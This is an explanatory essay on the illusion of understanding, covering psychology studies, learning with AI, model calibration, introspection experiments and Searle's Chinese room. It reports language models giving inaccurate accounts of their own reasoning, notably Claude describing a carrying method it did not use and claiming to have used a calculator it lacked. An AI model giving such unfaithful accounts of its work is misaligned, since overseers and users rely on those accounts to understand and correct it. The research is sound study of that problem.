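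Children show the illusion too. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran two studies with 48 children each, from kindergarten to the fourth grade, and also had adults rate the children's explanations. Outside ratings are useful because a drop in someone's own rating shows only that she changed her mind, and her first rating could have been the accurate one.

### Explaining a zip and doubting snow

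Meyers and colleagues found that after people tried to explain one thing, they also rated their understanding of other things lower. Trying to explain a zip, for example, made people less sure that they knew how snow forms. This drop can't be explained only by the usual account, in which people who try to explain a zip run into the gaps in their knowledge of zips.

A second rating tends to be lower than the first, even if nothing happens in between, so the researchers ran two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, that included comparison groups who explained nothing. Explaining still lowered people's ratings of things they hadn't explained. The explaining and comparison groups were unequal in size, which suggests that more people dropped out of one than the other, and those who stayed may have been more reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in the last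 experiment, where the dropout problem was worse.

People may have a general sense of how knowledgeable they are and use it to rate their understanding of both zips and snow. One embarrassing failure would then lower that general sense, and with it their ratings. If so, a rating of 5 for "how snow forms" is fairly weak evidence of how well someone understands snow.

People still get by with a shallow understanding of everyday things. Keil, whose research did much to show how shallow it is, argues in *Folkscience* (2003) that people have skeletal expectations about how things work and can judge whom to rely on for the rest. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, adds that scientists may be in much the same position. Someone who overrates her understanding of refrigerators can buy one, use it for fifteen years and find a good repairer, so her mistake causes no trouble until she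 has to repair the refrigerator herself.

### Whether the feeling is mostly overconfidence

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that scientists and laypeople both use the feeling of understanding as a cue that an explanation is good. But he argued that the feeling comes partly from two biases unrelated to whether the explanation is true. The first is overconfidence, or being surer than one's record justifies. The second is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it.

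An explanation can feel right after the event whether or not it is true. Suppose a newspaper reports that a footbridge collapsed because its bolts had rusted. This seems obvious to us, given the sea air. If the paper had instead blamed the wind for setting the bridge swaying, that would have seemed obvious too, because the bridge was so light. We can't use the feeling to decide which explanation is true. Trout also points out that false theories in the history of science gave their supporters the same feeling. In his view, only the accuracy of an explanation can make the feeling a valid cue.

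Ylikoski objects that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations. Trout relies on the general claim that people are overconfident, but critics had already argued that much of this apparent overconfidence comes from the studies' methods. If the critics are right, this seriously weakens Trout's argument. The overconfidence Rozenblit and Keil found was not general, since people in their experiments judged their knowledge of facts fairly well. Their experiments therefore support Trout's distrust of the feeling of understanding better than his own evidence does.

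Unlike Trout, Ylikoski keeps the notion of understanding, because he doesn't identify it with the feeling. Henk de Regt made a similar reply in 2004. He argued that even if Trout is right about the feeling, his argument doesn't apply to a scientist's skill in using a theory, which is distinct from the feeling.

Stephen Grimm defended the feeling in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009), arguing that an explanation feels right when it fits what a person already believes about how the world works. The feeling can be a useful guide if those beliefs are mostly accurate, but it will mislead her if they are badly wrong. This would explain why an experienced mechanic's hunch about an engine deserves attention, while an alchemist's feeling of understanding was such poor evidence. It also means that the feeling is least reliable in subjects we know little about, where we would most like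 a guide.

### What "neither sufficient nor necessary" leaves open

Trout and his critics agree that a person can have the feeling of understanding without understanding. A person can also understand without having the feeling, so the feeling is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. These facts don't show that the feeling is worthless as evidence, though people sometimes think they do.

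Imagine that 100 students watch a video about locks. Half of them can then solve problems about locks they haven't seen before.

| | Can solve new problems | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Feels that she understands | 40 | 30 |
| Does not feel that she understands | 10 | 20 |

Of the 70 students with the feeling of understanding, 40 (57%) can solve the problems. Of the 30 without it, 10 (33%) can. Half of all the students can solve them, so the feeling is weak evidence of ability. Now suppose that only 5 of the students who cannot solve the problems have the feeling, instead of 30. Then 40 of the 45 students with the feeling (89%) can solve the problems, and the feeling is strong evidence. In both cases it is neither sufficient nor necessary for the ability. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often the feeling occurs in students who have the ability than in those who don't, and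 that has to be measured.

A person's ratings can also be informative even if she overrates her understanding of everything. Suppose someone rates her understanding of locks 6, refrigerators 5 and zips 4, when an expert would rate it 4, 3 and 2. Her ratings are poorly calibrated, because each is two points too high, but they are in the right order, so she can still use them to choose which of the three to repair. Rozenblit and Keil's main result is that people's ratings are too high, which doesn't establish how well people rank the things they understand.

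Reading researchers have measured how well people's feeling of understanding matches their actual comprehension. They have people read several texts, judge how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. They then calculate the correlation between each reader's judgments and scores, where 1 means the reader did best on the texts they felt surest about and 0 means no relation. In their 2007 review *Metacomprehension*, John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko put the average at about 0.27, which is a weak relation and much lower than most readers would expect.

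Ylikoski (2009) doubted that people could easily learn to do better, citing the same research on reading, but one method does seem to help. Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson (2003) had readers summarise each text before judging how well they understood it. The figure rose to about 0.6 when readers wrote the summaries some time after reading, but summaries written straight after reading helped little. This is probably because nearly everything seems clear while the text is still fresh. After a delay, readers have to rely on what they remember, as they will in the test, so trying to write a summary can show them what they haven't understood.

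Low scores can make people's self-knowledge look worse than it is. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes the finding that poor performers overestimate themselves much more than competent people do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, notes that part of this is regression to the mean, and that researchers dispute how much. Test scores depend partly on luck, and the people with the lowest scores have, on average, had worse luck than others. One of them could judge her ability perfectly but score below it because of bad luck, and so seem to have overestimated herself.

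### Students who felt they learned less

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared how much 149 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard felt they had learned with how they did on a test. For one class, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to a polished lecture and the other half to active learning, with the same content. The two halves swapped for the next class. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students listened and took notes. In the active class, students first tried the problems in small groups, and then the instructor went through the solutions.

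After each class, the students rated statements about how much they had learned and took a multiple-choice test. They scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class, but rated their learning about 0.56 standard deviations higher after the lecture. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort of struggling with a problem as a sign that they weren't learning, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were.

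This is strong evidence that the feeling is a bad way to choose between teaching methods. A student who picked her courses by it would tend to pick the ones that taught her less. But the result doesn't mean that the students who felt surest did worst. Suppose the students in each class who understood more also felt that they understood more, and a good lecture added one point to the feeling of everyone who heard it. The difference between the classes would be the same, but the feeling would still be a decent guide to which students in each class had understood.

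Online videos, like lectures, are a smooth form of teaching. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people who watch them are likely to assume that once they understand what they can observe of a phenomenon, they also understand the mechanism underneath. Viewers can't get stuck while watching a video, just as the Harvard students couldn't get stuck while somebody else solved the problem.

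### How often "aha" is right

The feeling of understanding is a more reliable guide with puzzles. In a typical one, a person sees the words "pine", "crab" and "sauce" and has to find a fourth word that goes with all of them, which is "apple". Some people try words one after another, while for others the answer comes suddenly, with a feeling of "aha!".

In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) asked people, each time they solved a puzzle, whether the answer had come with an "aha" or they had worked it out step by step. On the word puzzles, 94% of the "aha" answers were correct, compared with 78% of the step-by-step answers. On a visual puzzle, the figures were 78% and 63%. Part of the difference may come from the time limit, because someone working step by step can offer a best guess when time is nearly up, while someone waiting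 for an insight has nothing to offer until it comes.

The feeling is also unusually reliable on these puzzles because their answers are easy to check. Anyone who thinks of "apple" can see within a second that pineapple, crab apple and apple sauce are all real things. If she thinks of "tree", it fits with "pine" but not with "sauce", and the "aha" never comes or quickly fades. Explanations of how refrigerators work can't be checked this way, which Rozenblit and Keil suggested was one cause of the illusion. The 94% figure applies to word puzzles, so we shouldn't expect sudden insights about the economy to be right as often.

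Researchers can also produce the feeling for wrong answers. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Hilary Grimmer and colleagues (2022) used related words to lead people towards wrong solutions to anagrams. False insights were fairly common, but people felt them less strongly than correct ones. The feeling's strength therefore still carried some information about whether an answer was correct, even in an experiment designed to mislead people.

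An "aha" about one thing can make people more likely to believe something else. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed 300 people statements with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People who solved the anagram rated the statement as more likely to be true, even when it was false, and the effect was strongest when they reported an "aha". Unscrambling "lithium" gives no evidence about how much it weighs, but people treated the pleasure of solving the anagram as if it did.

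### Explanations of an AI system's decisions

AI systems can give people an explanation of almost anything, including the systems' own decisions, and each explanation can leave people with a mistaken feeling of understanding.

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan, and an explanation tool shows how each factor affected the applicant's score. For example, her income raised it by 8 points and her short time in her job lowered it by 15. This is called a local explanation because it covers only one decision. After reading several, a customer may feel that she knows how the program works in general. But the same income might add only 2 points in another application, or count against the applicant if the loan is very large, and she can't work out when from the explanations she has read.

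For *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training a spreadsheet-like display of such explanations, based on SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Forty people took part in sessions with a researcher and another 107 online. They felt they understood the system less well after the researchers examined their understanding, as had happened with zips and can openers. This time, though, people had learned about the system through explanations meant to help them understand it. An explanation can be correct about one case and still leave the reader with a false impression of understanding the rest.

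### Illusions of understanding in science

Ylikoski argues that scientists, despite their expert training, are in one respect worse off than Rozenblit and Keil's participants. A participant could read the expert's account at the end and see what she had missed, but a scientist working on an open problem has no such account to compare hers with. She also depends on colleagues in other fields, and she can't learn what they understand from her own feeling of understanding. If she has spent years mastering a difficult theory, she may mistake understanding the theory for understanding what it is about. For example, an economist can be fluent with a model of unemployment and still be unable to say what would reduce unemployment.

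Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools will make such illusions more common. They describe scientists who hope to use AI to read and summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse datasets too large for people to handle, and judge other scientists' work. A scientist who relies on such a tool may believe she understands a subject more deeply than she does, because the answers are always available.

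They also describe an illusion about breadth. Suppose psychologists start using language models in place of human participants because it is cheap. They will tend to ask questions that a model can answer in text and drop others, such as how people learn to ride a bicycle. After some years, they may believe they are exploring all of psychology when they are exploring only the part they can study with language models. In a third illusion, scientists believe the tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

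Messeri and Crockett's paper makes an argument based mostly on earlier research into how people think. It doesn't measure how often scientists have illusions of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* likewise predicts that illusions of deep understanding will increase as outside information becomes easier to get, because people tend to believe they "know" whatever they can easily look up. Experiments from before chatbots support this. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) found that people who had looked up explanations on the internet then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects they hadn't looked up.

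Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is less gloomy. He argues that all explanations are incomplete and that scientists who try to refute their own theories will keep noticing this. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration is a good remedy for the hindsight that worried Trout, because a researcher who wrote down that the bolts would fail can't later persuade herself that she had always expected the wind to cause the failure.

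### What people learn with help from AI

Some recent experiments have measured both what people can do alone after using AI and how much they think they have learned. The results are mixed.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). The students practised mathematics problems with or without help from GPT-4 and then took an exam without it. Those with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better in practice than students with no AI, but 17% worse in the exam. They did not think they had learned less. Other students used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. Compared with the students without AI, they did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam, although they believed they had done better.

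Students in both groups seem to have judged their learning partly by how well the practice had gone. That is usually reasonable, because a student who solves twenty problems alone has probably learned something. But doing well in practice is no longer reliable evidence of learning when something else does part of the solving.

People also misjudge their performance while they are still using AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with an AI assistant. They scored about 3 points higher than people in an earlier sample without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their performance. The experiment measured how well people did with AI, so we can't infer from it what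 anyone learned.

*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025), reports experiments in which more than 10,000 people looked into a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read a language model's summary wrote shorter and more generic advice than those who had followed web links. They also felt that they had learned less, and on average they were right.

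Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar result in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers tasks that used a software library new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group found the tasks easier, but the unassisted group reported learning more.

The experiments differ in too many ways besides age to show that adults can tell when AI has done the work for them and schoolchildren can't. The programmers may have noticed how little of the code they had written, and the people who read a summary may have noticed how little they had to say when they started writing. The Turkish students had worked through many problems and seen correct solutions, which feels much more like learning.

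These results, like the one from the Harvard physics course, are averages over groups. A school can use them to predict that its students will overrate what they have learned from a chatbot, but not which students will. A student can check her own learning by closing the chatbot, waiting a day, and trying a problem she hasn't seen before.

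## A model's confidence and its explanations of itself

People use the feeling of understanding to decide whether to act, keep looking or ask someone else. A language model makes a similar choice when it answers a question or declines to. We can look for a signal that guides this choice, without assuming that the model feels anything.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". The network gave that answer a probability, which the software may or may not show. The model can also state its confidence in words ("I'm 90% sure") or give an account of how it reached the answer.

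In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resembles a person's feeling of knowing. A group of internal patterns, active by default, pushes the model to reply that it can't answer, and patterns for familiar names suppress this group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it has no record of a Michael Batkin when asked about him. When the researchers strengthened the patterns for familiar names, the model named a sport for Batkin.

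This signal can mislead. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" patterns, even though the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that people's sense of what they have memorised can also come from familiarity.

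### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. In the invented example below, a model gives 100 answers at each of three confidence levels, first to familiar questions and then to changed ones.

| Stated confidence | Correct on familiar questions | Correct on changed questions |
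|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| 95% | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the familiar questions. On the changed ones it is just as confident, averaging 78%, but only 43% of its answers are right. Its confidence still helps predict which answers are right, since those given with 95% confidence are right more often than those given with 60%.

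A system can also be well calibrated while relying entirely on memorised answers. For example, the table of 8,000 sums could answer 99 whenever a pair is missing. If it assigns 100% confidence to stored pairs and 1% to missing ones, its confidence matches its hit rate across all 10,000 pairs, even though it can't add.

Nor does calibration guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that guesses among four options and always says "25%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never separates a good answer from a bad one. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which is the average of

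(p − y)²,

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The guessing model scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. A model that gets 90% right and always says "90%" is no better calibrated, but scores 0.09. Unlike tests that reward guessing, the Brier score gives a model its best expected result when it states its true confidence.

### Measurements of stated confidence

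ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. Each model went through the questions three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. These are some of the results. The third column sorts answers into ten bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and hit rate.

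| | Correct | Average gap (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 6.7 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score they could have got by guessing and always giving their confidence as 25%. The best models did about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, but one volunteer isn't enough to represent people in general.

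ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration differ, because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The two models they compare have the same Brier score to three decimal places, so that comparison shows little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the point better, since they are almost equally accurate but the gap is twice as large for Gemini.

A quarter of the questions were about a single word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Calibration on these questions measures how accurately a model estimates the limits of its memory, and understanding the story wouldn't help. Another quarter were about facts the model had no access to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models mostly gave their confidence on these as 25%, although more than 25% of their guesses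 were right.

### Confidence after a change

A few studies have checked whether calibration holds when conditions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried several ways of correcting the probabilities that models gave their answers, using one set of questions to set the correction and another to test it. When the two sets were in different languages, the best correction reduced the average calibration gap from 14 points to 8. But one variant that had worked well on familiar data did worse than no correction when it was applied to a different set of mathematics problems.

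*CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. The improvement in calibration carried over to a set of science questions and a set of trivia questions, though calibration on unfamiliar material "remains challenging", according to the study. A more direct test would give a model familiar and altered versions of the same problem, such as the kiwi question with and without the sentence about small kiwis, and compare its confidence with its accuracy on each version.

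A model's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), rewording the request for an answer barely changed the stated confidence (average robustness score 0.986). Rewording the request for the confidence itself changed it more (0.913), and smaller models were less stable.

A model whose stated confidence is badly calibrated may still have a better estimate of its accuracy internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from models' internal activity, but that stated confidence depended on a nearly unrelated direction in that activity. (Signals in unrelated directions can still rise and fall together, so this alone doesn't show that stated confidence and the internal estimate differ.) When the researchers adjusted the activity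 so that stated confidence followed the internal estimate, calibration improved a lot.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers at Anthropic also compared how a model solved a problem with how it described its method. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the internal patterns that led to its answer, 95.

One pathway estimates the total, the other looks up the last digit in what is effectively a memorised table of one-digit sums, and neither carries a one.

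When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described using the schoolbook method, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 95. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two pathways, so the model hadn't switched to carrying.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Training strengthened whatever internal computation produced correct totals. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying, so its explanation does not have to match its computation.

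The model's false explanation is poor evidence that it doesn't understand addition. Although it couldn't say how it used its one-digit sums, its pathway for last digits also worked in settings that hardly look like arithmetic. The same pattern for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the end of an astronomical observation that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active when the model worked out the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

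A model's written explanation can also be accurate, but this seems to depend on the problem. Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation to check whether its step-by-step reasoning showed the steps it had used or a plausible argument for an answer it already had. For the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the model working from the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace suggested that it had guessed.

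### Whether explanations predict behaviour

A reader could correctly predict Claude's answer to 27 + 48 from its explanation that it carries the one. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's answers even if it wrongly describes how the model produces them. Several recent studies test only whether explanations help with prediction.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease. Each model made a decision and explained it. Five other models then predicted what that model would decide about a similar case that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

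These gains look small partly because the predictions were often right anyway. The researchers therefore also report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. The actual reductions ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

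To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanations with ones from models in other families that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations did slightly better in every family. For GPT-5 models, the benefit was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Models with no access to GPT-5's workings could therefore provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it probably came from stating sensible reasons for the decision.

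In about 6% to 15% of cases, the explanation also misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and models predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. A weaker judge model gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without an explanation, below the 50% expected from chance, which suggests that it often declined to guess. Part of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often. Explanations that a model wrote after answering helped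 slightly more than its step-by-step reasoning did.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a harder task. The models had to decide, for instance, whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, and then say what change to its description would reverse the decision. Each description had only two to four features, so the researchers could run a model on every combination of feature values and find the smallest change that reversed its decision.

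When asked for any change that would reverse their decision, the models nearly always gave one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 often described the largest house it was allowed to, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest such change, the models usually changed too little. In a task about people's incomes, the share of changes that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest effective change only 14.9% of the time. For the one model that the researchers checked, 91.4% of the failed changes also failed under 50 rewordings of the question, so inconsistent decisions don't explain its failures.

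The effect of size is unclear. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text slightly so that their own judgement of it would change. The models had from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. Larger models succeeded much more often (the correlation was 0.87), with each doubling in size associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the success rate. That rate of increase can't continue for long, because success can't exceed 100%. The tasks were also easier in one respect. A model can often reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", and nobody knew the smallest edit that would have worked.

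All ten models came from two older families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5. The 2025 study found no clear relation between general ability and success. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations improved with size among Qwen 3 models but not among the commercial ones. Increasing size may help small models but make little difference once a model is reasonably capable.

### Experiments on introspection

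A model can predict behaviour without observing its own internal states. Van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence that models can observe these states "mixed". Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models which sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

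Researchers can directly test a model's report of its internal state by putting a known state into the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activity for a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the network while telling the model that someone might inject a thought and asking whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say yes before mentioning the word, name the right concept and stay coherent. The results for Claude Opus 4.1 follow.

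| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best place and strength | Success in about 20% of trials |
| Nothing injected | No claims of an injected thought in 100 trials |
| Random pattern injected more strongly | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept injected during unrelated yes-or-no questions | No increase in "yes" answers |
| Concept injected, with only a general question about anything unusual | 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection |

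The control with unrelated questions matters because an injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes. The lack of false alarms also makes lucky guessing unlikely. But even with the best settings, the model succeeded in only 20% of trials. After one injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the rest of its description, such as how an injected thought "feels".

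Other researchers have found the same ability in open models, with similar limits. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms in 80 control trials on two models, but both models often noticed an injection and named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that success depended heavily on the concept. One model detected 242 of 500 concepts in at least 32% of trials, and the other 258 less often.

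The prompt can matter even more, and a model's denial can be as unreliable as its claim. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model almost always denied an injection, although its internal activity showed signs of detecting it. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

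Singh and colleagues question what the successes show. In Lindsey's main experiment, only the trials with an injection contained anything odd, so a model could succeed by noticing oddness. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't tell the prompts from injections when given "manipulation of the text" as a third option. They were detecting something, but their reports aren't enough to conclude that a thought was injected.

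The researchers couldn't run this test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its internal activity. Another of Lindsey's experiments partly answers the objection. Claude models could name a concept injected while they read a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly, so they were not simply mistaking the injection for text. But Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector might follow a simple rule, such as reporting an injection whenever internal activity passes a threshold, without representing its own states at all. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looks for the mechanism by changing hidden states while keeping the visible text the same. It identifies some components that affect whether a model reports a change and others that affect where it says the change occurred.

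An internal state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a pattern associated with pain changed what models did, and models could be trained to name the pattern without error. Without that training, they reported pain hardly more often than in matched control trials, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points.

### What "I understand" adds to a test

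A model can produce the sentence "I understand" because people often write it. As with people's feeling of understanding, the sentence's value as evidence depends on how much more often it accompanies success than failure, which we have to measure with transfer tests.

Once a model has been tested on a topic, its claim to understand that topic adds almost no evidence, and it can't make up for a failed test. But its confidence can help with cases nobody has tested. Suppose a medical model correctly diagnoses 80% of patients with unusual symptoms. If testers have found that, for such patients, its "95%" diagnoses are right 95% of the time and its "50%" diagnoses half the time, a doctor can use its confidence to judge how far to trust its diagnosis of a new patient like them. Calibration on textbook cases wouldn't justify the same trust.

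A model's explanation of a decision can be more useful evidence than its statement "I understand", because the explanation gives a tester something specific to check. If the model says that it would have judged a patient to be at low risk with a blood pressure of 110, she can change the blood pressure to 110, ask again in a new conversation, and see whether the model now judges the risk to be low. She can't predict any particular answer from "I understand" alone, so she can check that claim only by running the transfer test she would have needed anyway.

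## Whether understanding needs conscious experience

Some philosophers think a computer could pass every transfer test we gave it and still understand nothing. Only some of their reasons concern conscious experience.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but he has rules in English that tell him which symbols to pass out when others come in. Unknown to him, one batch is a story and another is a set of questions about it. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the rules lead Searle to hand out the Chinese for "no", although the story doesn't say whether he ate it. Searle's answers become so good that nobody outside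 can distinguish them from a native speaker's.

Searle was replying to researchers who held that a computer with the right program literally understands stories. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man in the room does not understand Chinese.
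4. So running the right program is not enough to understand Chinese.

This still allows for machines that understand. Searle thinks that brains are such machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would understand too. He also accepts that we could rationally think a robot had a mind if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we should drop that belief once we learn that a formal program explains everything the robot does.

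According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can. But he gives the right answer when we ask him in Chinese what the customer ordered, and has no idea when we ask in English. His two sets of abilities seem hardly connected, so a defender of the systems reply can say that there are two systems in one head. Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it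 passes the test, and the dispute is about whether passing is enough.

He adds that if the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because someone could interpret what goes in and out of it as information. This argument is less convincing, because if we had to fix the interpretation before the test, as Freeborn requires for networks, a stomach could not give correct answers to new questions.

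In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot that has a camera and can walk and hammer nails. Searle says that this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still only follows rules about the symbols' shapes.

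### What the argument rests on

The third premise may rest on how things seem to the man. Searle says it is "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand the stories. If his only evidence is an inner sense of not understanding, the premise depends on how reliable that sense is. Most of the evidence that the feeling of understanding misleads people comes from people who feel they understand but lack the ability. A critic of Searle needs cases of the opposite error, in which people have the ability but don't feel they understand. This error also occurs, as when the physics students felt they had learned less from the class that taught them more.

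But the man in the Chinese room has better evidence than a feeling that he doesn't understand Chinese. He can't translate the story, say what it is about or use a Chinese menu to order a hamburger, all of which a speaker of both languages could do. So on the functional view too, he doesn't understand Chinese as an English speaker. The reliability of his feeling matters more if he infers from it that nothing in him understands Chinese. People can't observe most of the processing that lets them recognise a face, so he may not be able to tell by introspection whether running the memorised program amounts to understanding.

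The argument may instead rest on the claim that symbols alone carry no meaning. Searle writes that a computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". He later argued that programs are not enough for minds, because programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form is not enough for content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls this his "Derivation from Axioms". On this reading, the man only illustrates a general point about programs, and psychologists' findings about the feeling of understanding are irrelevant to it.

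Searle argues that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Critics can reply that a computer simulation of adding 347 and 286 does produce their sum. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, so neither example settles the matter.

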